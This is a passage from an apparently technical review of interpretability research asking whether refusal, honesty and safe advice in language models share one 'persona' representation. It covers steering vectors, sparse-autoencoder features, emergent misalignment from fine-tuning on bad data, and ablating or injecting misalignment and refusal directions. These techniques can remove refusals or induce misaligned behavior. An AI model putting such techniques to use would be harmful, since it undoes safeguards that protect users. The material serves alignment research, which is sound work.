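The audit also steered Qwen3-8B with two vectors at once, for all 171 pairs of the 19 general traits. In 64 pairs both traits stayed strong, in 67 one trait dominated, and in 40 both collapsed. All 40 collapses involved two steerable traits. This could mean that incompatible characters compete for control of the model, or that two full-strength vectors disturb the model more than one does. Pairing each trait vector with a random vector of the same size would help distinguish these explanations, but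 the audit includes no random controls of matched size, a limitation acknowledged in the paper.

One result from gpt-oss-20b hints at a separate mechanism for refusal. The model would not produce the evil answers needed to extract an "evil" vector, so Zeng and colleagues extracted one from a less safe fine-tuned version and added it to the original. The evil score averaged about 62, with a standard deviation of 44, so the answers varied widely. Even with the vector added, some answers were still refusals. In those, the model's written reasoning began to move toward harmful content, then returned to its safety policy.

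### Features that induce misalignment

A sparse autoencoder supplies candidate directions without requiring a comparison between characters. Wang and colleagues began with 2.1 million features of GPT-4o and picked the 1,000 whose activity had risen most after fine-tuning on bad data. They steered the original model with each one, limited incoherent answers to 10%, and kept the ten features that produced the most misalignment. The "toxic persona" feature had the strongest effect. Several others were related to sarcasm, and the rest mostly to fiction and narration.

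The ten features have different effects. When the researchers scored categories of misbehavior separately, the toxic persona feature made GPT-4o recommend more illegal actions but did not reduce its factual accuracy, while a feature for sarcasm and satire did. No fine-tuned model's pattern of misbehavior matched that of any single feature. So one direction does not control all misbehavior, even though that is where the evidence for personas is strongest. A defender of the persona account could reply that a comic-book villain has no reason to get facts wrong, and that different bad characters should fail in different ways. That seems fair, but it makes the account harder to refute, because almost any pattern of effects fits some character.

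Vetter and colleagues added a control that many steering studies lack. They selected features in four open models by reading descriptions of what activates them, looking for themes such as jailbreak personas, manipulation and mockery. In three of the models, they also steered with 50 features drawn at random from the same pool, which consisted of the 200 features that fine-tuning had shifted most. For each feature, they recorded the highest misalignment rate it reached with no more than 10% of the answers incoherent. The averages were:

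| Model | Selected features | Random features |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 4.63% | 0.06% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.22% | 0.06% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 3.28% | 0.20% |

This comparison is more demanding than one with random vectors, because the random features are also real features that changed during fine-tuning. It makes general disruption an unlikely explanation. The averages are low because only 25 of the 126 selected features across the four models induced any misalignment.

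Other results from the study fit a single persona less well. The three strongest features in Gemma 2 produced three kinds of misbehavior in answer to the same prompt: megalomania, rigid moralizing about gender, and calls for mass mobilization. The features best at causing misalignment often failed to remove it from fine-tuned models. In a Gemma 2 model trained on bad medical advice, strengthening a feature for polite expressions of uncertainty cut misalignment from 27.50% to 1.25%. That feature might be part of a careful persona, or the model might just have hedged its answers and the judge might have scored hedged answers as aligned.

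### How separate mechanisms can pass

In the previous section's toy model, the sum of two unrelated directions steered both behaviors. A broader contrast is likely to combine more unrelated directions. For example, the default Assistant differs from the average of several hundred characters in calling itself an AI, writing plain prose, offering help and being cautious, and the Assistant Axis combines all these differences into one vector.

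Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Many Are My Names*, used a sparse autoencoder to study the Assistant in Gemma 3 4B and found several kinds of feature. Some make the model respond as the Assistant. For example, a model playing a school janitor stops playing him and starts to explain how it would approach the role. Others keep the model in the janitor role but add the Assistant's habits, such as repeatedly asking whether it can help. Identity and habits can therefore change separately, at least in this small model. Danilov and colleagues also found features that distinguish detached answering from immersion in a role or story, and they link these to drift along the Assistant Axis. If the axis partly measures immersion, steering toward the Assistant could make answers safer by pulling the model out of the fiction, regardless of the Assistant's own character.

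A direction can also affect many behaviors by amplifying whichever character is active. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) describes a direction derived only from the default Assistant's choices between tasks. Steering with it moved the probability of choosing a given task from about 0.05 to about 0.95, on average, across six personas. On open-ended prompts, however, the same direction could make an evil persona more evil and a contrarian one more contrarian. In an ordinary assistant, a direction like this might strengthen refusal, honesty and careful advice together, and so be mistaken for a representation of good character. Repeating the experiment while the model plays a villain would distinguish the two, because a direction that represents good character should make the villain behave better.

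Steering sometimes favors an answer's letter over its meaning. In *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026) extracted directions from multiple-choice questions about whether a behavior is taboo, normal or expected in a given setting. They then changed which letter stood for which answer while keeping each direction fixed. Under all five new arrangements, steering favored the letter that had been correct during extraction more than it favored the intended meaning. In two of them, it pushed slightly against the intended meaning. A component with only 15.4% of the vector's squared length accounted for 96.3% of this letter effect. On another dataset, of moral judgments about actions, steering favored the intended meaning more than the letter. A persona direction taken from multiple-choice answers could therefore raise scores on several safety tests merely because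 the safe option had the same letter in all of them.

Overlap between directions, as in the toy model, can also produce spurious effects, because steering along one direction moves the state along the other. In *How Far Can You Steer?*, Raj (2026) measured this spillover in four open models by steering with the vector for one behavior and scoring the others. The seven behaviors included refusal, sycophancy, hallucination and corrigibility (acceptance of correction). The cosine between two vectors predicted the effect of one on the other's behavior only modestly, so geometric overlap does not fully explain the spillover. The rest could come from shared causes, but it could also come from nonlinear processing in later layers, so a low cosine does not show that a spillover effect reveals a persona.

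### Different vectors with the same effect

Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, raise a more basic objection. They argue that behavior can never single out one steering vector as the right one. Let o(h) be the list of scores that the model gives to every possible next token when its state at some layer is h. For a small push αv,

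o(h + αv) ≈ o(h) + αJv

where J, the Jacobian, is the matrix that records how much each score changes when each entry of h changes slightly. Now take any vector v₀ that J sends to zero, so that Jv₀ = 0. Then

J(v + v₀) = Jv + Jv₀ = Jv

and steering with v + v₀ has the same first-order effect as steering with v. Multiplying v₀ by any number gives another equivalent vector, so there are infinitely many.

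The algebra is correct, but it requires a nonzero v₀, which may not exist. J has a row for every token in the vocabulary and a column for every entry of h. It usually has many more rows than columns, so its shape doesn't guarantee that it sends any nonzero vector to zero. Venkatesh and Kurapath argue that in practice most directions have almost no effect on the output. As evidence, they report that activations from 200 prompts varied appreciably in only 59 of 4,096 dimensions at the middle layer of Llama 3.1 8B. But if each prompt contributes one activation, the activations cannot vary in more than 199 dimensions. Also, a direction along which activations vary little may still affect the output. Venkatesh and Kurapath acknowledge that they did not verify the link between variation and effect.

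Their best-known experiment compares a vector extracted as the usual difference of averages with one extracted as the first principal component of the activations. For sentiment in Llama, the two vectors had a cosine of −0.54, yet their effects on the trait score were nearly the same. Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the scores, was 0.19, and researchers conventionally call anything under 0.2 negligible.

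Vectors this different can have the same effect. Suppose later layers use only the second coordinate of a two-dimensional state. The vectors (0.88, 0.48) and (−0.88, 0.48) have a cosine of about −0.54, but adding either one raises that coordinate by 0.48.

The two vectors could also produce nearly equal scores because neither had much effect. To rule this out, we need to know how far each vector moved the trait from its unsteered level. Venkatesh and Kurapath plot trait scores against steering strength and state that steering works, but their tables of trait results give only the differences between steered conditions. Without the size of the steering effect, a d of 0.19 is hard to interpret.

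The paper's own measurements of the token scores are also hard to reconcile with the theory. Adding a random perpendicular vector of the same length to v should have changed the scores very little if the added vector lay mostly in directions that have little effect through J. In Qwen2.5-3B, it shifted the scores 85% to 105% as much as steering with v had, and in Llama 54% to 84% as much. So the added vectors changed the output a great deal, but the trait classifiers mostly failed to detect it. The classifier scores did shift more in a further test on familiar prompts, where d was about 0.7 for truthfulness and agreeableness, which the paper attributes to noisy classifiers.

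The objection shows that a vector isn't necessarily *the* honesty vector just because steering with it makes a model more honest. It is weaker against the claim about a shared persona. In the two-dimensional example, the vectors share the coordinate that affects behavior and differ only in the one that nothing later in the model uses. A persona representation could likewise be a subspace that several later mechanisms use. Any vector with the right component in that subspace would then steer all of them, even if it also had components that none of them use.

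We can test whether all safe behaviors depend on a single persona coordinate by comparing two vectors, extracted by different methods, that change harmless advice by the same amount. If they do, the two vectors should also have matching effects on refusal and honesty. If one vector changes honesty and the other doesn't, either the vectors change the advice through different mechanisms or at least one of them also affects something other than that coordinate.

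### When steering is unreliable

Even a vector that works on average can fail on many individual prompts, or shift the model's behavior in the wrong direction on some of them. Braun (2025) investigated why in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, using 36 sets of two-choice questions about the behavior and personality of Llama 2 7B Chat. Steering was more reliable when the activation differences between paired examples pointed in similar directions, and when the positive and negative examples were well separated along the final vector. Seven ways of wording the extraction prompts gave vectors that pointed in different directions but performed about equally well. This is some independent evidence that many vectors can steer the same behavior.

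Braun suggests that steering fails when a straight line poorly approximates how the model represents a behavior. If so, a negative result is hard to interpret. If a persona vector changes refusal but not honesty, the two behaviors may have separate mechanisms, or the persona's representation may be curved or many-dimensional, and the vector may capture it only in the contexts where refusals occur. Checking the agreement between pairs and the separation between classes before steering would at least show whether the vector was likely to steer well.

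### Controls that make the test informative

A matched control needs dozens of random directions of equal length, because a single one doesn't give a distribution to compare against. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026), a study of how models plan stories, reports that one random direction shifted the measured behavior by 6.6 to 7.8 percentage points at the higher strengths. The intended direction shifted it much more, by 18 to 34 points relative to the random one. But a six-point effect on honesty couldn't be attributed to the intended direction if the experiment had no control, or only one random vector that happened to have little effect.

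Raj used two further controls. The first was a vector computed after shuffling the labels of the positive and negative examples, which keeps the data but removes the contrast between the two groups. The second was a direction that alters the model's predictions on unrelated text as much as the steering vector does, since vectors of equal length can disrupt the model by very different amounts. The steering vectors clearly outperformed all the controls, but a vector that sums several separate mechanisms would too.

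Dose-response curves, which plot each behavior and coherence as the multiplier α goes from negative to positive, are more informative than a test at a single strength. If steering is simply breaking the model, the safe behaviors should decline at about the strength where coherence does. If they respond to a common persona, they should begin to change while the text is still coherent, and they should move the other way when α changes sign, unless they are already near their limit. Their curves may have different shapes because behaviors can have different thresholds. Wang and colleagues saw a similar threshold effect during fine-tuning. When 5% of the training data was bad, the toxic persona feature was already more active, but the misalignment score was still zero.

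Coherence scores detect severe damage to a model but miss subtler damage. Raj chose steering strengths that kept losses on three general benchmarks within a fixed limit, then tested the same settings on new questions. With a limit of one percentage point, only 37.5% of the settings still met the limit and changed the target behavior. With a limit of three points, 72.7% did. But some of the settings harmed abilities that the three benchmarks don't cover. This is a practical problem for studying safe behavior, because a steered model that has lost some of its knowledge may answer factual questions incorrectly and so look dishonest.

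The gains that Raj measured while choosing his settings correlated at 0.945 with the gains on unseen questions about the same behavior, which shows that the settings were not a fluke of the sample. To support the persona claim, the researcher also has to test new behaviors. This means fixing the direction, layer and strength before looking at refusal, honesty or harmless advice, and then scoring each behavior separately. The scoring should use open-ended answers where possible, because Gao and colleagues found that multiple-choice and open-ended tests of the same steering can lead to different conclusions.

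## Removing the direction and watching several behaviors

Steering shows that a direction can change behavior, and removing the direction tests whether the behavior depends on it. If refusal, honesty and harmless advice all depend on one persona representation, ablating it should weaken all three, while ablating a random subspace of the same rank should weaken none. This method follows Arditi and colleagues (2024), who found that removing a single direction stopped refusal and adding it induced refusal.

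In the most detailed experiments on removing personas, researchers studied emergent misalignment, so they were trying to remove a bad character rather than a good one. The experiments still show how the test works and how it can mislead.

### Extracting a persona from identical words

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) extracts the persona from Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, an open chat model, before any fine-tuning on bad data. The model first answers a question under a neutral system prompt. It then processes that answer twice, once after a system prompt that describes the writer as reckless and harmful, and once after one that describes the writer as cautious and helpful. The answer's tokens are identical both times, so any difference in the activations over those tokens must come from the system prompt.

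Nadaf did this for 12 questions in each of four domains (medicine, finance, sports and code) at 24 layers, which gives 288 difference vectors per domain. The four perpendicular directions that best account for a domain's vectors span its persona subspace within the 5,120-dimensional residual stream.

To compare two domains, let the columns of Uᵢ and Uⱼ be perpendicular unit vectors that span their subspaces, and let k be the number of columns. Then:

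overlap = (1/k) ‖UᵢᵀUⱼ‖²

where ‖·‖² adds up the squares of the matrix's entries. For two lines (k = 1), this is the squared cosine of the angle between them. It is 1 when the subspaces coincide and 0 when they are perpendicular. The average over the six pairs of domains was 0.513, about what two lines at 45° would give. Random subspaces of this size overlap by 4/5,120, or 0.00078, so the domains shared about 657 times as much as chance.

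That ratio is weaker evidence than it seems, because in so large a space almost any two related contrasts overlap far more than chance. Nadaf ran the same procedure with contrasts in writing style, such as formal and casual, and the style subspaces overlapped even more across domains (0.801). A more informative test is whether the persona is just a style. Nadaf merged the four persona subspaces into an eight-dimensional core, did the same for style, and found an overlap of 0.182 between the two cores. About 82% of the persona core lies outside the style core, which counts against the idea that the subspace only encodes tone. The overlap is still over 100 times chance, so a reckless writer and a careful one do differ somewhat in style.

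Even with identical answers, every pair contrasts a reckless writer with a careful one in similarly worded prompts, so part of the shared core could encode "harmful advice" rather than a character. Extracting the direction also can't show that the model acts on what it encodes.

### Removal during and after training

To find out whether the subspace affects behavior, Nadaf extracted a separate version of it at layers 18, 24 and 30 of the model's 48, and removed it with a generalization of the ablation formula:

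h ← h − QQᵀh

The columns of Q are perpendicular unit vectors that span the subspace at that layer. If Q has only one column, this is ordinary ablation of one direction.

Nadaf fine-tuned the model on risky financial advice with this ablation active throughout, then switched it off for testing. Fine-tuning without the ablation made 27.7% of answers to unrelated questions misaligned, while fine-tuning with it produced no misaligned answers out of 2,100. Ablating a random subspace of the same rank at the same layers instead left the rate at 27.5%.

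Nadaf also tested the reverse by adding the subspace's leading direction to the original model, which had never had any bad training. When the added vector was 20% of the typical length of an activation, 5.6% of answers were misaligned. This rose to 19.8% at 25% and 45.4% at 30%, where 98% of answers were still coherent. A random vector of the same length produced no misalignment at any of these strengths. At 50%, adding the leading direction left fewer than one answer in 20 coherent.

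The timing and place of the removal made a large difference:

| Where the subspace was removed | Misaligned answers | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Activations, during training | 0.0% | 27.5% (random subspace) |
| Activations, after training | 17.7% | 28.2% (random subspace) |
| Weight updates, during training | 26.6% | 26.7% (no removal) |

Removing the direction from an already misaligned model reduced the misalignment by only 36%, with an uncertainty range of 17% to 52%. Nadaf suggests that the finished model may also express its misalignment through other routes, or that ablation may work less well when applied after training. The data can't distinguish between these explanations.

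Post-training might have relied on a persona representation to make an ordinary assistant honest and careful, yet removing that representation from the finished model might weaken this behavior only partly. A small effect would therefore be little evidence about how the behavior arose.

### Why editing the weights failed

In the experiment in the table's last row, Nadaf removed the part of every gradient update that lay along the persona subspace, in the matrices that write to the residual stream, and misalignment developed as usual. When Nadaf kept *only* that part, the misalignment rate was 11.5%, and the model learned the bad financial advice about half as well. So fine-tuning can raise misalignment without writing directly into the subspace. For example, it might change what earlier layers compute, and later layers with unchanged weights might then turn the result into activity in the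 subspace.

Nadaf also edited the weights of trained models in three ways, and none of the edits removed the tendency. One edit took a direction separating a misaligned assistant from an aligned one, subtracted the part that overlaps with quoting a villain, and removed the remainder from the original model. The model's preference for misaligned answers fell slightly (by 0.233 on a standardized scale). Its ability to depict a bad character fell more (by 0.460), though the difference between the two drops could be due to chance. Another edit deleted the persona component from the weight changes of models that were already misaligned. This component made up only 0.3% of the change, and deleting it had no selective benefit.

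For the third edit, Nadaf cleared the subspace from six matrices in the original model and then injected the persona direction. Misalignment appeared at the same dose as in the unedited model. When Nadaf extracted the subspace again from the edited model, about 97% of it lay inside the cleared subspace.

No training followed the edit, so the edited weights didn't recover, but the layers that Nadaf didn't edit can still write to the same coordinates. The unchanged dose is less surprising given that injection adds the direction straight to the stream, bypassing the edited matrices, and that the later layers that respond to it were largely intact. All three results are based on the probabilities the model assigned to prewritten answers, because Nadaf didn't have the edited models write new ones.

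### What the successful removal took away

Training with the ablation also removed the reckless financial advice the model had been taught to give, so the drop from 27.7% to 0.0% was not a clean removal of a bad persona. The fine-tuned model gave such advice in 90.2% of the scored answers on that topic before the ablation, and in 0.0% after training with it. Nadaf had required this figure to change by no more than five points.

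Part of this collapse follows from the scoring. The same alignment rating determines whether an answer is broadly misaligned and whether it is recklessly bad financial advice, so anything that raises the rating everywhere lowers both numbers. The ablation might also have removed something other than a misaligned persona, such as the model's capacity to represent any bad character, or any character at all. Another of Nadaf's experiments gives reason to worry about this. Barring fine-tuning from writing to a set of directions that misaligned models share reduced the model's margin for depicting a capable villain on request from 9.31 to 3.50, while a random constraint left it at 9.56.

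Alternatively, the model may have learned to give reckless advice only when the subspace is empty. Nadaf switched the ablation off before testing, so the fine-tuned weights were running on activations unlike those they had trained with. Such behavior would be a conditional persona of the kind Dubiński and colleagues describe, with the ablation as its cue. Scoring the model with the ablation left on would test this explanation.

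The random control is also weaker than it looks, because a random four-dimensional subspace typically contains only about 0.08% of the stream's squared length, and the persona subspace contains much more. Nadaf acknowledges that the comparison can't distinguish this subspace from any other subspace that the model uses heavily. Removing the style subspace, which Nadaf had already extracted, in the same way would have been a useful control, but Nadaf reports no such run.

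The persona subspace overlaps with the Assistant Axis (average cosine 0.565), so the ablation might have worked by disrupting the assistant in general. To test this, Nadaf removed the part along the assistant direction from the subspace and repeated the training run. Misalignment was again 0.0%, so the result doesn't depend on that overlap.

It is less clear whether fine-tuning uses the subspace as information about the *writer*. Nadaf compared the first training step on insecure code with that on the same code framed as teaching material. The insecure version pushed the model harder toward misaligned answers for 69% of the prompt groups, as a persona account predicts. But the difference was only about 7% of the push that the two versions shared, and ordinary chat data pushed harder than insecure code did. After full training, the insecure-code models gave misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2%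 of the time and the teaching models 4.5% to 8.0%, the reverse of the original finding. These results come from one model at one size, in which insecure code has little effect. They don't undermine the removal result, but they weaken the case for calling the subspace a persona.

### A second removal study

Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, Inverting, and Preventing a Misalignment Persona*, ran removal experiments on other sizes of Qwen2.5. They fine-tuned the 32-billion-parameter model on bad medical advice and extracted a direction from the difference between its misaligned and aligned answers. Ablating that direction in a band of later layers reduced misalignment from 21.4% to 9.8%, while a random ablation left it near 22%. Ablating it at every layer reduced misalignment to 3.1% but also made the model somewhat less coherent.

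Ablating a direction taken from a model trained on insecure code didn't remove the medical model's misalignment. If both models had become misaligned by adopting the same bad character, and a single direction represented that character, ablating the direction from either model should have worked.

Drake and Eberstadt also ablated the persona direction during training. They fine-tuned the 32B model on insecure code with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which leaves the original weights alone and trains a small addition to them. Without ablation, 4.75% of the model's answers were misaligned. Ablating the persona direction cut this to 1.6%, compared with 4.4% for a random direction. The model kept the narrow skill, writing insecure code at a rate of 8.0%, similar to the control's 10.4%. Because this skill was scored independently of alignment, the result is some evidence against the worry that ablation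 works only by preventing the model from learning the bad data. But the misalignment rates are low, and each condition had only one training run.

Steering against a direction during training can have the opposite effect from removing it. In a 7B model trained on bad medical advice, steering away from the persona direction throughout training raised misalignment from 24.2% to 49.7%, averaged over three runs. Random steering left it at or below the usual level. Drake and Eberstadt think the optimizer overcompensates. Suppose the training data is easiest to fit when the persona coordinate is 5. If steering subtracts 4 at every step, the weights must learn to produce 9, and the coordinate stays at 9 when the steering stops. Under ablation, the optimizer can't compensate, because the coordinate stays at zero whatever the weights do.

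The transplant in the paper's title is weaker evidence. Drake and Eberstadt took a persona direction from one version of the 32B model and added it to another that shared only its pre-training. This made 2.83% of answers misaligned, compared with about 1.1% for random directions. In explaining the design, they also write that the base model can't express the direction coherently, but in a later test it did, and both instruction-tuned models resisted.

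### Do misaligned models converge on one direction?

The failed transfer from code to medicine seems to contradict *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment* by Soligo and colleagues (2025). According to Nadaf's summary, models trained on different bad datasets had misalignment directions with cosine similarities above 0.8 at nearly every layer. Ablating one model's direction in two others removed 90% of the misalignment in one and 78% in the other.

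The format of the training data could explain much of the disagreement. The datasets behind the convergence result consist of bad advice on medicine, finance and extreme sports, all written as answers to people's questions. Li and colleagues found that the directions from medical advice and insecure code were nearly perpendicular. When they rewrote the medical dataset as code but kept its content, the new direction had a cosine of only 0.46 with the original. But the original medical direction had a cosine of 0.80 with one from a chat dataset about unpopular tastes in art and music, which contains no dangerous advice. Similar directions may therefore reflect a similar format as much as a similar character.

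The similarity between directions also depends on how researchers measure it. Activations vary far more along some directions than others, and two averages can look alike because both contain a lot of this common variation. Whitening rescales the space so that activations vary equally in every direction. Drake and Eberstadt found that whitening reduced the cosine between the financial and sports directions from 0.57 to 0.04. Code and medicine were the most similar pair after whitening, at 0.27. For comparison, directions from separate training runs on the same insecure code had cosines of 0.75 to 0.84.

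Two perpendicular directions can both lie within a four-dimensional subspace, so ablating the whole subspace could stop two kinds of misalignment even if ablating either direction stopped only one. This would explain why the transfer failed even though Nadaf's shared core includes code. If so, removing the four-dimensional subspace during training on insecure code should also prevent misalignment. Nadaf tested the removal only with financial and sports advice.

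Some of the convergence among advice-trained models extends to the parts that produce the direction. Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, examined three fine-tuned copies of a 3B Qwen model. They ranked the attention heads, which are the parallel units within each attention step, by how far each one moved the model toward its misalignment direction. Three heads were in the top five for all three copies. Giving the top five heads the outputs they would have had in the original model reduced misalignment more than doing the same with random heads:

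| Training data | Unedited | Top five heads restored | Random heads restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial advice | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Extreme sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

The test used only nine prompts, and the researchers computed all three directions from the same set of answers, which the medical model had written. That probably made the rankings look more alike. All three datasets contain advice, so the study can't show whether the same heads matter for code.

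Misalignment therefore seems to involve several related directions. A common cause of safe behavior could also span several dimensions, so a researcher who ablates only one could miss it.

### How separate mechanisms can pass a removal test

Ablating a subspace instead of a single direction reduces the risk of missing part of a persona, but increases the risk of disabling unrelated mechanisms. In the toy model, ablating one direction disabled two unrelated mechanisms, and ablating a four-dimensional subspace could disable four in the same way.

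The mechanisms could also be separate but depend on a common bottleneck. For example, refusal and careful advice might both depend on information about what the user is asking for. If a few attention heads carry that information, disabling them would damage both behaviors, even though neither the heads nor the information encodes a character. The heads that Haseeb and Tahir found could be a bottleneck of this kind, since replacing a head's whole output replaces everything it carries. Testing unrelated tasks that need the same information would help to detect such a bottleneck.

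### Repair by later layers

Removing a direction can also understate how much the model uses it, because backup components can compensate for the loss. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found in *The Hydra Effect* that when they ablated one attention layer of a language model, another layer compensated. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) extends this to individual attention heads and to ordinary text from the training distribution. It reports self-repair across many later layers in several models, but the amount varied between heads, and the repair was imperfect and noisy.

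Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that much apparent repair comes from components that were already active, rather than from backups that switch on. They studied how four chat models judge statements true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried about half of the effect on the verdict. Ahmad and colleagues changed the strength λ of the signal in those neurons, where 1 is the normal signal, 0 is no signal and −1 is the signal for the opposite verdict. They then measured how much each later component contributed to the verdict:

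E(λ) = own + γλ

Here "own" is the part of the contribution that doesn't depend on the signal, and γ is the component's fixed response to the signal. If γ is negative, the component opposes the signal and is called a counterweight.

Suppose a signal adds 5 to a verdict and a counterweight with γ = −2 takes away 2, for a total of 3. Removing the signal also removes the −2, so the verdict falls by 3 rather than 5, even though no new component has switched on to compensate. Of the 81 later components that the signal could reach, 68 responded to it reliably, and 52 of those acted as counterweights. Lines fitted at three strengths also predicted the contributions at intermediate strengths fairly well.

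For the persona claim, the fall of 3 is the right measure of how much the behavior depends on the signal. But such falls are hard to compare across behaviors. If refusal has a strong counterweight and honesty has none, removing a persona direction that drives both would affect them very differently. Removing the direction in stages would help distinguish a counterweight from a backup, because a counterweight should respond in proportion to how much of the signal is gone, while a backup should do little until the loss passes some threshold.

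### Effects the model never uses

Removing a direction can produce the illusion that Makelov and colleagues identified, just as restoring one can. In the earlier two-number example, later layers read only the second number. Ablating the diagonal direction (1, 1)/√2 turns the state (2, 0) into (1, −1). The behavior changes because the second number goes from 0 to −1, even though the model itself never varied that number when using this state.

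In one of their real examples, an edit along such a direction reduced the model's preference for the correct name by 46.7%. Tanyel and Ayvaz report that replacing the output of the entire MLP layer containing the direction instead increased that preference by 8%. They also note a reply by Wu and colleagues (2024), who argue that such effects can still be meaningful. This could be true, for example, if the layer contains two real signals that normally cancel, so that editing one reveals the other. Makelov and colleagues thought this was unlikely to be common, because their analysis predicts such directions in almost every MLP layer between two communicating components.

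This problem is less likely to affect the persona experiments than the disputed cases. Makelov and colleagues argue that it is less likely in the residual stream than inside an MLP layer, where many directions have no effect on the layer's output. Nadaf edited the residual stream, as did Drake and Eberstadt, and both papers computed their directions from contrasts instead of searching for the largest effect. Nadaf's injection result is more vulnerable than the removal during training, because a large added vector could activate a pathway that the model rarely or never uses.

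### Removing the assistant's own persona

All the successful removals above reduced misbehavior, but preventing a bad persona from forming doesn't show that safe behavior depends on a good one. The studies also give each answer a single alignment rating. If removing a direction made advice safer but left the model just as dishonest, the overall rate of misbehavior would fall without showing that only the advice had improved.

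Nadaf's first weight edit, made to an ordinary model, was meant to remove the direction that separates misaligned from aligned assistants. It made misaligned answers slightly less likely. If that direction also sustained good conduct, removing it should have made such answers more likely. This is weak evidence against a common cause, though, because the edit probably left much of the direction in the residual stream, for the same reason that the third edit did.

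A more direct test is to weaken the assistant's persona in an ordinary model, for example by ablating the Assistant Axis. The result would depend heavily on the value that replaces the model's coordinate along that axis. Suppose the coordinate is 8 when the model plays the Assistant and 6 when it plays a villain. On the scale that Ahmad and colleagues use, the Assistant is at 1, the villain at −1 and the midpoint of 7 at zero. Standard ablation sets the original coordinate to 0, which is −7 on that scale and far beyond the villain. Refusal, honesty and harmless advice might then all fail because the model is in a state it never normally enters. Ablating a random direction wouldn't reveal this problem, because the model's coordinate along it is usually close to zero already and would barely change.

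Setting the coordinate to 7 would remove the difference between the two characters and keep the state in a familiar range, much as activation capping does. Setting it to 6, the villain's value, would test whether that change is enough to weaken all three behaviors.

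## Changing one safe behavior while leaving the others alone

Steering and removal experiments test whether several behaviors change together, but separate mechanisms can also produce that result. The most direct test of the separate-mechanisms explanation is to search for dissociations, by trying to change refusal without changing honesty or harmless advice, and then trying to change honesty alone. If each behavior has its own mechanism, some edit should disable one and leave the others intact, as one did in the toy model. If they all depend on a single persona representation, an edit to that representation should affect them all, unless some are more sensitive than others.

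### Double dissociation

Neuropsychologists have long used this kind of reasoning to infer the structure of the mind from the effects of brain injuries. Davies (2010), in *Double Dissociation*, traces the standard definition of a double dissociation to Hans-Lukas Teuber. In 1955, Teuber discussed damage to the temporal lobes that impairs visual discrimination but spares touch. Such damage might show only that vision is more easily impaired than touch, so Teuber wanted a second case in which damage elsewhere impaired touch but left vision normal. The two cases together form a double dissociation.

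Karl Lashley's work on rats shows why changing one behavior without affecting another isn't enough to establish that the two have separate mechanisms. Destroying more than 15% of the cortex seriously disturbed a rat's ability to run a complex maze, but the habit of running a simpler one survived the loss of as much as 50%. Destroying 30% would therefore disrupt the first habit and spare the second, even though both may depend on the same tissue.

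Language models suit this method better than patients do in one respect, because an experimenter can make both edits to copies of the same network. Neuropsychologists compare different people and have to assume that their minds had the same structure before the injury. They also assume that damage removes components without adding any. Ablation roughly satisfies this second assumption, apart from the backup problem, but fine-tuning doesn't, because it can add new ones.

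Even a double dissociation doesn't prove that there are two mechanisms, and its critics include Dunn and Kirsner (2003), in *What can we infer from double dissociations?* An earlier framework by the same pair, as Kadlec and van Rooij describe it, identifies a stronger pattern called a reversed association, which does imply at least two processes. In a reversed association, two behaviors move in opposite directions between some conditions and in the same direction between others. These figures are invented:

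| Condition | Refusal of harmful requests | Honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 85% | 80% |
| Edit A | 95% | 60% |
| Edit B | 60% | 90% |
| Edit C | 50% | 50% |

A single variable, caution, could explain why edit A harms only honesty and edit B harms only refusal, even though this looks like a double dissociation. A more cautious model refuses more often and also denies knowing things that it knows. Edit C rules out caution as the only cause, because a model with so little caution should have scored above 90% on honesty. This inference assumes that more caution always pushes each behavior in the same direction. The other cause could be general damage from edit C, so the experimenter still has to check the model's other abilities.

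*Double Dissociation and Isolable Cognitive Processes* raises a different objection. It describes a simple electrical system that researchers damaged one piece at a time, and concludes that double dissociations in a modular system typically don't reveal the modules. A double dissociation could be similarly misleading about a persona. Suppose the persona's representation has two dimensions that normally rise and fall together, with refusal depending mostly on one and honesty on the other. Editing each dimension separately would produce a clean double dissociation within a single persona representation.

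Davies replies that double dissociation was meant to provide evidence, not proof. Like other scientific evidence, it supports separate mechanisms when they explain the results better than the alternatives do. A double dissociation in a language model should therefore make separate mechanisms seem more likely, and how much more depends on how well the experiment rules out general damage and a persona with several parts.

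### Perpendicular directions can still interact

One way to look for a selective edit is to choose a refusal direction r that is perpendicular to an honesty direction v. Ablating v then leaves the state's component along r unchanged at the layer where the edit happens, but it can still change that component at later layers. Suppose the state is (3, 2), where the first number is the component along v and the second is the component along r. If a later layer adds the first number to the second, the state becomes (3, 5). Ablating v before that layer changes the state to (0, 2), so the layer adds nothing and the component along r ends at 2 instead of 5.

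Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, found this kind of interaction in chat models. They started with the usual refusal direction, the difference between average activations on harmful and harmless requests, and used an optimizer to find a second, perpendicular direction that also controls refusal. On 128 harmful requests, ablating either direction weakened the other in later layers.

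They therefore proposed a stricter standard, representational independence. Two directions λ and μ are representationally independent if, at every layer ℓ in the chosen set,

cos(h_ℓ, λ) = cos(h_ℓ with μ ablated, λ)

cos(h_ℓ, μ) = cos(h_ℓ with λ ablated, μ)

The ablation applies at each layer, so the definition also covers indirect effects that build up through the network. In practice, the optimizer penalizes departures from these equalities, so the directions it finds are only approximately independent.

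The search found several such directions that each affected refusal more than random directions did, though each new one had a smaller effect. In Gemma 2 2B, ablating more of them together removed more refusals, and ablating four or more removed more than ablating the usual direction did. Combining the usual directions from different layers did not produce a similar gain. This suggests that the independent directions capture different parts of refusal rather than the same one.

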